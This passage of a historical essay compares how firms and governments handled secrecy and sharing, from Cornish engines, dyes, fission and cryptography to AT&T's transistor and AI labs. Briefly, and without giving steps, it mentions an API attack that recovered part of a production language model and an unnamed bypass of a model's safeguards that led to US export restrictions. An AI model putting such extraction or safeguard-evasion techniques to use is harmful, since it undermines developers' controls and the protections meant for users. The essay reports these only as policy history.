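Meyer's account does not explain why the new firms become secretive when they do. Bessen and Nuvolari offer an explanation, illustrated here with a made-up example. Suppose a yard of cloth costs 10 cents to make on an old handloom. On a new power loom it costs 4 cents, plus 2 cents for the machine. Few mechanics know how to build power looms, so the new mills cannot yet supply the whole market. Customers still need some handloom cloth, so the price stays at 10 cents and the new mills make a profit of 4 cents a yard.

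One of the new mills now finds a way to cut its running cost from 4 cents a yard to 3. If it keeps this secret, it earns 5 cents a yard and its rival earns 4. If it tells the rival, both earn 5. The price doesn't change, since both mills were already selling all the cloth they could make. The first mill loses nothing by sharing, and it gains if the rival tells it something useful next year.

Later, mechanics become plentiful and power looms drive out handlooms. Competition among the new mills lowers the price to 6 cents a yard, which just covers their costs. A mill that finds the same one-cent saving can now keep it secret, sell at slightly below 6 cents and take its rival's customers, making a profit of almost a cent a yard. If it shares the saving, the price falls to 5 cents and neither mill makes a profit.

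Even in the early period, the mill could earn more by patenting its improvement and charging the rival half a cent a yard. Bessen and Nuvolari argue that it shares the improvement instead because licences take time and trouble to negotiate, especially when both firms expect to make many small improvements. In their model, a patent is worth over four times as much after the old technology has gone, which makes negotiating a licence worthwhile.

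American power looms fit this pattern closely. William Gilmour did not patent the loom he introduced in 1817, and charged another mechanic $10 for the drawings. A competitor, the Boston Manufacturing Company, patented its loom and charged other mills a single fee of $15 for each one they used, while a loom in its own mill earned more than $200 a year. After 1821 the company's chief mechanic stopped taking out patents. By 1833 power looms had replaced handlooms for coarse cloth, and from that year the number of loom patents rose sharply. Profits on machinery also fell, from about 50 percent above the cost of making it around 1820 to 5 to 10 percent for the company's successor by the late 1830s.

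| Technology | Years of sharing | Older alternative | How the sharing ended | Fit with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornish engines | 1811–1904 | Other mining methods abroad | The mines declined | Partial |
| American power looms | 1817–1833 | Handlooms and imported cloth | Patents multiplied once power looms had taken over | Good |
| Bessemer steel in America | 1866–1877 or 1885 | Iron rails and imported steel | The pool shut out new firms | Good for 1877, weaker for 1885 |
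| Home computers | 1975 to the late 1970s | Large computers | Members founded competing firms | Poor |

For steel, whether the model fits depends on when sharing ended. American Bessemer steel first made up more than half of the rail market in 1877, the year the pool closed to newcomers. But Meyer has open discussion lasting until 1885, and steel had 97 percent of the market by 1884. If Meyer is right, some sharing outlasted the old technology. Profits didn't fit the model. One large mill earned 20 to 30 percent a year on its capital from 1876 to 1878, and 130 percent in the boom year of 1881, when the model predicts much lower profits.

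Cornwall is a loose fit because it produced so much of the world's copper in the 1820s that mines elsewhere can hardly have set the price by themselves. The investors' shares in several mines explain the *Reporter* better. Home computers are the worst fit. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Machine That Changed The World; Interview with Steve Wozniak, 1992* (1992), Wozniak recalled that the club wanted to overturn the dominance of companies such as IBM. But the club's companies had a reason to keep secrets as soon as they wanted the same customers, even though the old technology was still there and IBM was still far bigger than any of them.

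The cases therefore support a looser version of the explanation, in which firms share while it costs them little profit and stop when rivals could use what they share to take their customers. The disappearance of an old technology is one thing that can put rivals in that position.

All these cases come from a biased sample, because firms that kept their methods secret and clubs that soon disbanded left far fewer records. Historians can study Cornwall because a library in Redruth has an almost complete set of the *Reporter*. The newsletters are the only extensive contemporary record of the Homebrew meetings, according to the Computer History Museum's *Homebrew Computer Club newsletters*. A few failures are known. People several times suggested a version of the *Reporter* for the engines of the textile districts, but nothing came of it. In 1855 engine users in Manchester set up an association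 to compare their boilers, which identified firms by number unless they agreed to be named, but only a small share of users joined. Nobody knows how many similar attempts failed, so the cases can show how sharing worked where it lasted, but not how often firms in the same position chose to share.

### AI before and after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, large companies lost little business by sharing AI methods. Google used neural networks to improve its search engine, translations and photo service, and earned its money from advertising. If Facebook used a method from a Google paper to recognise faces in photographs, Google lost hardly any searches. Publishing papers also helped Google recruit.

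OpenAI's GPT-3 is a better test of whether having a product is enough to make a company secretive. OpenAI was selling access to the model in 2020 and still described in detail how it was built. But hardly anyone else was selling a comparable model, so a rival who read the paper could take few customers from OpenAI. By 2023, when both OpenAI and Google began to withhold their methods, they were competing for the same customers.

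This fits the looser explanation but fits the strict version poorly. AI still competes with an older alternative, people doing the work themselves, and has replaced them in only a small part of the economy. A shortage of chips also limits how fast the labs can expand. In the cloth example, a firm loses nothing by sharing under these conditions.

The difference is probably in how the labs set prices. The power-loom mills all sold much the same cloth at the price of handloom cloth. AI labs often charge far less than hiring a person would cost, which suggests they watch each other's prices more than wages. Their products also differ in quality, and a business customer can often switch to a better model by changing a few lines of code. A lab short of chips would still rather use them for the customers who pay most.

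DeepSeek published its methods well after competition had become intense, but its hedge-fund owner had other income, as Cornish investors had other mines. The labs that rely most on selling access to models share their methods least. This fits the explanation, but there are only a few such labs, and safety concerns were growing in the same years.

### Dyes that rivals could analyse

Dye makers found it harder to keep secrets, because every customer had a sample of the product. In the 1870s the makers of a new yellow dye, chrysoidine, tried to keep its composition secret. August Wilhelm Hofmann, a leading chemist in Berlin, analysed it and published the result in 1877. Once chemists knew a dye's structure, they could often work out how to make it.

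Germany had no national patent law until 1877, and its early dye firms had grown partly by copying British and French colours. By then the largest firms had discoveries of their own to protect. Under the new law a firm could patent a process for making a chemical, but not the chemical itself, so a competitor who found another process was free to use it. It was also hard to prove which process a competitor had used. In 1891 German lawmakers addressed both problems for new dyes by extending a process patent to the substance made with it and requiring anyone selling an identical substance to prove that it came from a different process.

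Patents made the dye firms disclose their reactions, but the firms often left out the temperatures, catalysts and techniques needed to make the dyes on a large scale. During the First World War the United States seized thousands of German chemical patents and licensed them to American firms. Those firms still struggled to make some of the dyes, and after the war DuPont hired chemists away from Germany to get the missing knowledge.

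In *Innovation without Patents* (2012), the economic historian Petra Moser tested whether this link between analysis and patents held more widely, using the catalogues of four world's fairs between 1851 and 1915. The catalogues list inventions whether or not they were patented, so they avoid some of the bias in records of successful sharing, although firms could still choose not to exhibit their most secret processes. About nine in ten British exhibits in 1851 had no patent. Whether inventors patented their work depended mainly on their industry, and much less on the cost of a patent. Inventors rarely patented chemicals at first, when secrecy worked well. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, published in 1869, made chemicals easier to analyse, and the share of chemical inventions with patents then rose substantially, and more than in other industries.

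The periodic table may explain only part of this. Most dyes consist of the same few elements, chiefly carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, so dye chemists needed a theory of how the atoms are joined. Chemists developed one in the same years. Either way, better analysis weakened secrecy, and inventors then turned to patents, which disclosed at least part of what they knew.

### Reading a training method from a model

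AI has not reached that stage, though rivals can learn some things by querying a model through its API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, including one of the models' basic dimensions, for under $20. OpenAI then changed its API to make this harder. But the final layer is a small part of a model, and rivals can't learn how to train a better one from its size.

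Someone who has downloaded a model's weights is roughly in the position of a chemist with a pure sample of a dye. They can read the architecture and the exact value of every weight from the files. But a chemist who knew a dye's structure could often work out how to make it, whereas nobody can yet work out from billions of weights the full list of training data, the order in which it was used, or the experiments that led the developers to choose it. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, which shows that the passages were used in training but not how much they helped.

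A rival can use distillation to imitate a model without learning how it was trained. A dye maker could similarly match a competitor's colour with a different chemical. Distillation takes customers from the original developer but adds little to public knowledge, and a patent on the training method would not stop it. A rule like the German one of 1891 would not help much either, because two models can give similar answers after very different training, whereas two identical samples of a new dye were good evidence of the same process.

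AI labs therefore have less reason to give up secrecy for patents than the dye firms had. That could change if researchers learned to infer a training method from a model's finished weights. Developers of open-weight models would lose their secrets first, and some might respond by keeping their next models closed.

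## How state interests closed nuclear physics and tried to close cryptography

The physicists who stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940 did so because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. They had no commercial interest in secrecy, and most of them disliked it. The US government at first left the decision to them, but later made it a crime to disclose atomic secrets.

### Szilard's plan of 1939

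When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, a process called fission, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, before anyone knew that uranium could undergo fission. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, recounts that Szilard patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The leading British physicists thought his reaction would not work, and the versions he then had in mind would not have. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

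Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938. The next month Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that a cautious scientist should play the possibility down, whereas Szilard thought caution meant assuming it would happen and preparing for it.

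On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group he believed was working on fission. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to send a cable if the physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention that anyone wanted to keep it secret. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had given up the idea of secrecy, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

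The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, voted to delay publication. Fermi was outvoted and asked the journal to hold the papers back. When they learned of the French paper, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. He also expected the French to agree to secrecy eventually, because otherwise the Americans would see French results without sharing their own.

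At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban, cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals. The journals would certify who had been first, but would not print the papers until it was clear that no harm would follow. Authors would still get credit, though later than usual. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts so that physicists could still build on each other's work.

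The plan won wide support. Two prominent British physicists backed it, and its organisers expected the journal *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also detected neutrons from uranium, promised to withhold further papers. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to go along.

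The French refused the proposal. In their first reply, around April 5, they called it "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had detected neutrons. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless kind that uranium gave off some seconds after fission, but Joliot still wanted to publish.

Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but his group also had practical reasons to refuse the pact. They doubted that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. The news service had also wrongly described their discovery as a confirmation of the Washington result, so they may have felt that they were already losing credit. Even if everyone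 kept the pact, manuscripts passing between four countries would probably reach Germany. And a bomb seemed many years away, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough U-235, the rare form of uranium that could make a practical one.

Szilard's prediction about the French was wrong because Joliot's group cared more about being first than about seeing manuscripts from New York, and so did better by publishing. The prediction would have been right in the earlier two-lab example, where each lab does better by withholding, whether or not the other publishes.

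On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It prompted a British physicist to warn his government and three German scientists to write to the authorities in Berlin. Both countries then began official research, so publication helped to start the German programme that Szilard feared. The paper may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to ask for support.

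### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America carried on. Szilard asked a new government committee on uranium to act on secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, much as companies have to pay more to scientists who cannot publish. The committee rarely met and did almost nothing, though at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

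Szilard had already held back a paper of his own, written in February, in which he concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Carbon was the obvious candidate, and that spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that it absorbed very few. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, also asked him to.

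German physicists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This may overstate the effect of secrecy, because another German physicist traced the absorption to impurities in the graphite, and some historians believe that the army rejected purer graphite because of its cost. Even so, the army would have known from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth paying for.

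In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which fuelled the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay the paper. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process without noticing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

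By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, whom Szilard had helped to convince, was chairing a National Academy of Sciences subcommittee on uranium publications. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, about 18 months after fission was discovered, the committee controlled what American physicists published on it.

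The war was the main reason this attempt succeeded. Germany was defeating France as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, replied that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". American physicists also no longer had to worry that the French would publish first, because the war had silenced them. Protecting the authors' credit cannot explain the success, since Weisskopf had offered the French much the same thing.

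Breit's plan was also better organised. He wrote on behalf of a national academy, whereas Weisskopf had been a refugee writing to a friend. The 1939 plan needed every laboratory to recognise a dangerous result and hold it back, while Breit needed only the editors to cooperate. His committee could catch papers like the one from Berkeley, where the physicists had not seen the danger.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded from their absence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

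After the war, Congress replaced voluntary censorship with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category, "restricted data", which covered all data on making atomic weapons or the material for them unless the government had declassified it. The penalties included death. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes an early test of the limits of such control. Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, studied pre-war papers and the government's published history of the project. They worked out that an explosion could set off a bomb by squeezing its core. The Nagasaki bomb worked this way, and the method was still secret.

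When the group submitted a book for review in 1946, the reviewers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory wanted the government to make no comment, because asking for specific deletions would confirm the secret. The head of the bomb project insisted on removing the section on the design anyway, and the group agreed. Other physicists could still work out the design themselves.

### Inventions kept secret during the war

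The US government also kept thousands of inventions secret during the war, from radar to synthetic rubber. From July 1940 the patent office could forbid applicants to disclose an invention, and from 1941 offenders risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Examiners referred applications that concerned national defence for review, and a recommendation from any one of four agencies was enough for a secrecy order. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. In November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of them at once, leaving fewer than 800 in force, mostly on nuclear energy.

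Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the mass cancellation to measure the harm done by secrecy. Officials had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret, which ranged from up to five years for those filed in 1940 to a few months at most for those filed in 1945. For each filing year, Gross compared the secret patents with others in the same field and then looked at how the gap changed over the war. If secrecy held back later inventors, the patents that had been secret longest should have done worst relative to the others.

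This held for organisations without government research contracts. After these adjustments, their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one later citation than those from 1940. Contractors' patents showed no such difference, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions. The effect was strongest for citations in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years, until inventors returned to the ideas.

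Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Firms with a larger share of their patent applications under secrecy orders were less likely to patent in the same field after the war, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. The decline was mainly among small firms and those without government contracts. Some firms may have continued the research and relied on trade secrets instead, but Gross thinks the decline would then have been largest among larger firms.

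The orders kept inventions out of print. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and in other patents only after 1945. Foreign governments may still have learned about the inventions in other ways. Gross left out the atomic bomb project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945, so the results do not measure how much secrecy harmed nuclear physics.

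An AI lab that hides a training method can still use it to make money, whereas many of the wartime firms could not sell their inventions. The two cases are more alike in the harm to later inventors, since outsiders cannot build on the hidden work.

### Public-key cryptography

In traditional cryptography, two people who want to exchange secret messages must first share a secret key, which an enemy may intercept. Public-key cryptography removes this problem. In one version, Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 11 and 2. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends Bob 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends Alice the remainder when 2⁴ = 16 is divided by 11, which is 5. Alice then raises 5 to the power 3, Bob raises 8 to the power 4, and each divides the result by 11. Both get a remainder of 4, which they can use as their key although neither of them sent it.

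An eavesdropper who has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5 could find the key by trying every possibility. If the numbers have 600 digits or more, nobody has published a practical way to find the key on an ordinary computer.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered the main methods of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published their key exchange method in 1976, about two years after GCHQ had found it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT developed RSA, a way to encrypt messages with a public key, four years after GCHQ had found nearly the same system. GCHQ could stop its own staff from publishing, but this gave it a lead of only a few years.

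The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains why the government worried about open cryptography research. Foreign countries might adopt codes the NSA could not easily break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. American code machines also stayed in use for decades, so a discovery could compromise equipment the government could not quickly replace. But banks and other companies increasingly needed encryption to protect electronic data, so suppressing the research could also harm national security.

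In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only a home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that presenting cryptography papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The NSA's director denied that the agency was behind the letter, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that universities would defend the presenters if necessary.

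Later that year George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later the patent office forbade him to disclose it, under a 1951 law that had made the wartime secrecy powers permanent. Three engineers in Seattle who had designed an inexpensive voice scrambler received a similar order. After public protests, the office withdrew both orders in 1978.

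The NSA also tried to influence research funding. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest could seriously damage national security, and offered to discuss funding them itself. The foundation paid for both projects, but required Adleman to let it review any results that might need classification. This review could delay publication by up to 60 days. MIT objected to the wording of this requirement and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

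The NSA wanted a law to limit publication, but Congress did not pass one, according to The Encryption Compendium. Instead, a study group made up of academics and the NSA's top lawyer proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. An author who disagreed with the NSA could ask a committee of five for a second opinion, but did not have to follow either. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

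By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Submission was voluntary, so these figures don't show how many unsubmitted papers would have raised concerns. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" could slip through.

The NSA failed to close the field partly because the central idea was already public. When physicists began to withhold papers on fission, the carbon measurement and the route to plutonium were still unpublished. Cryptography also needed little equipment. A reader could check Diffie and Hellman's method with a pencil, while a physicist needed a neutron source and very pure graphite to test Fermi's result. The government's powers also had large gaps. A mathematician who wanted neither a patent nor a federal grant could ignore the secrecy orders and the funding conditions, and it was doubtful whether the arms export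 law applied to papers.

The researchers also had less reason to cooperate than the physicists had in 1940. There was no world war, and many of them thought the public needed strong encryption. Breit's reviewers were physicists who could discuss the danger with authors. The NSA, by contrast, would not fully explain what it feared, and the study group rejected compulsory review partly because its members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

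Cryptography was also an easy field to control in other ways. Wallerstein notes that it had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood their work. AI researchers now publish thousands of times as many papers.

The US government kept some control over encryption products for longer, restricting exports of strong ones until about 2000. It is easier to stop a product at the border than to suppress a method that mathematicians already know.

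### Government control over AI releases in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order on frontier AI models. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and made the NSA director responsible for deciding which models need special treatment. Under a voluntary framework, developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. The order ruled out using these provisions to require a licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

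Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

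Someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

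After about two weeks, the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press reported. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it abroad. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the government had used similar reasoning against academic research presented at open scientific meetings, because foreigners might be in the audience.

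Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reasoning fits AI models poorly. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model through distillation. But the same rules exempt software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

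The government also influenced a release without a formal order. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that officials had agreed to a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly consider such requests voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is critical of the administration, but the timing supports its argument. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the rules because officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

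### Restricting models instead of papers

| | Fission, 1940 | Cryptography, 1977–1982 | AI, June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the limits | Physicists and journal editors | The patent office and research funders, under pressure from the NSA | The Commerce Department and the White House |
| What they limited | Papers | Papers, patents and grants | Use of finished models |
| Force | Voluntary | Review of papers voluntary, patent orders compulsory | Export order compulsory, early access officially voluntary |
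| Result | Nearly complete censorship within weeks | Open research continued | Two models unavailable for 19 days, a third delayed |

Like the restrictions on fission research, the AI measures aimed to keep a dangerous capability from foreign enemies while a selected group kept its access. Breit sent sensitive papers to approved physicists, and the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5.

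But a physicist who read Fermi's carbon figure would have learned something about how to build a reactor. A customer who uses Fable may find a software flaw, but learns very little about how to train such a model. Withdrawing Fable therefore kept a tool from its users without hiding much scientific knowledge. The government could also reverse its decision, and did, but nobody could have taken back the carbon figure once it was published.

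The order came closest to restricting research when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models. Rozenshtein warns that controls on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Secrecy orders had a lasting effect on where small firms looked for patents. AI companies might similarly become more reluctant to let outsiders test their models if a bad result can take a product off the market, but three weeks of restrictions are too little evidence to tell.

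The government had little need to censor American papers on frontier models, because the leading American labs had already stopped publishing most of their methods, for both commercial and safety reasons. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, does publish its methods. Its position resembles that of Joliot's group in 1939, which could undo an agreement among everyone else by publishing a single paper. The war ended French publication within months, but nothing comparable has stopped DeepSeek from publishing.

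A government can restrict the equipment a method requires more easily than knowledge of the method. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting the use of advanced American chips through rented space in foreign data centres. The rule had not yet taken effect three days later, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In this respect, AI is closer to fission than to cryptography. Anyone can read DeepSeek's papers, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, just as building a bomb took uranium and factories to process it.

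## How outside rules kept the transistor and the human genome open

The US government wanted scientists to publish less about fission and cryptography, but it helped keep open two other fields that companies could have closed. In the 1950s, an antitrust lawsuit pushed the telephone company AT&T to share the transistor. In the 1990s, public funders made scientists release human genome sequences as they produced them, while a private company was trying to sell the same data.

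### Why AT&T taught other companies to make transistors

In the early 1950s AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made over 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, announced the transistor in July 1948, after keeping it secret for six months. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, as vacuum tubes did, but tubes were bulky and often burned out.

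In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to license its patents and give up Western Electric, which would be split into three companies. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) points out that high prices for transistor licences would have drawn attention to AT&T's power. According to PBS's *Deciding to Share* (1999), Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, favoured sharing the transistor because he wanted to show that AT&T shared its inventions willingly and expected transistors to improve faster if other laboratories worked on them too. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell, later admitted that "we couldn't make all the technical contributions".

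AT&T also had little to lose by sharing. It could use better transistors in its telephone network, and companies that made radios or hearing aids could not take its telephone customers.

In September 1951, about 300 people from Bell, the armed forces and military contractors attended a five-day symposium. Only US citizens and people cleared by the military could attend, according to EEJournal. They learned what transistors could do but little about how to make them. According to PBS's *Sharing the Technology* (1999), a company that wanted to learn how to make them had to buy a patent licence for $25,000, which counted towards its future royalties. The fee was roughly $245,000 in 2021 money.

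The following April, more than 100 people from the licensed companies spent over a week learning how to make transistors, and toured Western Electric's transistor factory in Pennsylvania. A Bell history quoted in EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* counts 40 licensees, 26 American and 14 foreign, though another historian lists only 34. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, attended. Engineers called the published proceedings "Ma Bell's Cookbook", and the Computer History Museum's *1952* describes them as the bible of the new semiconductor industry. Sony, then a struggling young company, bought a licence in 1953 and went on to sell over 1.5 million pocket radios.

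This was less open than publishing, because companies had to pay. But they all got the same terms, and they learned the practical techniques that patents often leave out. American dye makers lacked this knowledge after the First World War, even though they had the German patents.

To measure the effect, Nagler and colleagues compared 72 transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before 1952. After the symposium, the transistor patents gained extra citations equal to about 135 percent of the comparison group's average. An overlapping team had earlier estimated 52 percent, using a slightly different comparison. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because no other patents of the time were much like the transistor's. The licences may also have only sped up some inventions that would have happened anyway.

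Companies that had attended the symposia increased their patenting most in percentage terms, but those that had not attended accounted for most of the total increase. Both the teaching and the licences therefore seem to have helped. The royalty mattered less. AT&T had lowered it from 5 to 2 percent of a transistor's price in 1953, and citations did not rise further when it fell to zero in 1956.

### The 1956 consent decree

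*United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Biunno, 1981) records that the lawsuit ended in a settlement, known as a consent decree, before any witness had testified. AT&T had asked for help from the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research. *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983), an opinion by the judge who later approved AT&T's break-up, recounts the negotiations. According to AT&T's lawyer, the attorney general told him in 1953 that the company could easily find practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business. The secretary of defense then sent the attorney general a letter that AT&T had drafted, warning that the loss of Western Electric would harm the nation.

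In 1954 AT&T offered to license all its patents. Its shares had risen about 11 percent relative to those of other large companies as the talks progressed. Investors apparently thought keeping the company whole was well worth giving up some patent rights.

The decree of January 1956 made AT&T license its existing patents free of charge to all but General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had agreements to exchange patents with it. AT&T could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counts 7,820 free patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications, partly because Bell Labs had done so much wartime research.

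Watzinger and colleagues studied AT&T patents published before the lawsuit began, since the company might have changed what it patented afterwards. They matched 4,533 of these with about 70,000 patents from other companies that had the same year, technical field and number of earlier citations. Until 1954 inventors cited the two groups about equally. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the AT&T patents 17 percent more than expected from the comparison group, or about two extra citations a year for every 100 patents.

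Small, young companies and individual inventors cited the patents 32 percent more, and larger or older companies only 6 percent more. Small companies and individual inventors had few patents of their own to offer AT&T in exchange for a licence, so they had probably found it harder to get one. The three excluded companies, and a fourth that already pooled patents with AT&T, did not cite the patents more. That makes it less likely that citations rose because AT&T's inventions became more useful at about the same time.

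There was no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's telephone companies kept buying their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors could now use the patents but had hardly anyone to sell to.

AT&T built on its old patents slightly less, but this decline offset only about a third of the increase in others' building on them. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960. But regulators let AT&T earn a set return on its investment, so it could recover the cost of research from telephone customers who had no alternative. A company with competitors might have cut its research.

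### The Bermuda rules and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a publicly funded international effort to sequence human DNA, which means finding the order of its roughly three billion chemical letters. From 1991 US funders asked laboratories to release their data within six months, according to the US government's genome institute (NHGRI, 2003). In February 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put new sequences online within 24 hours, long before they could write a paper about them.

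John Sulston and Robert Waterston brought the idea of daily sharing from research on a small worm, where it had helped laboratories catch errors and coordinate their work. Early release also made genes harder to patent. The agreement had become formal policy by early 1998 (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*). Laboratories that broke it could expect the breach to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

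In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project, which had planned to finish in 2005, then moved its deadline forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft before that. Both groups published drafts in February 2001. Celera's draft used the public data, which anyone could download, but the Bermuda rules did not apply to Celera's own data.

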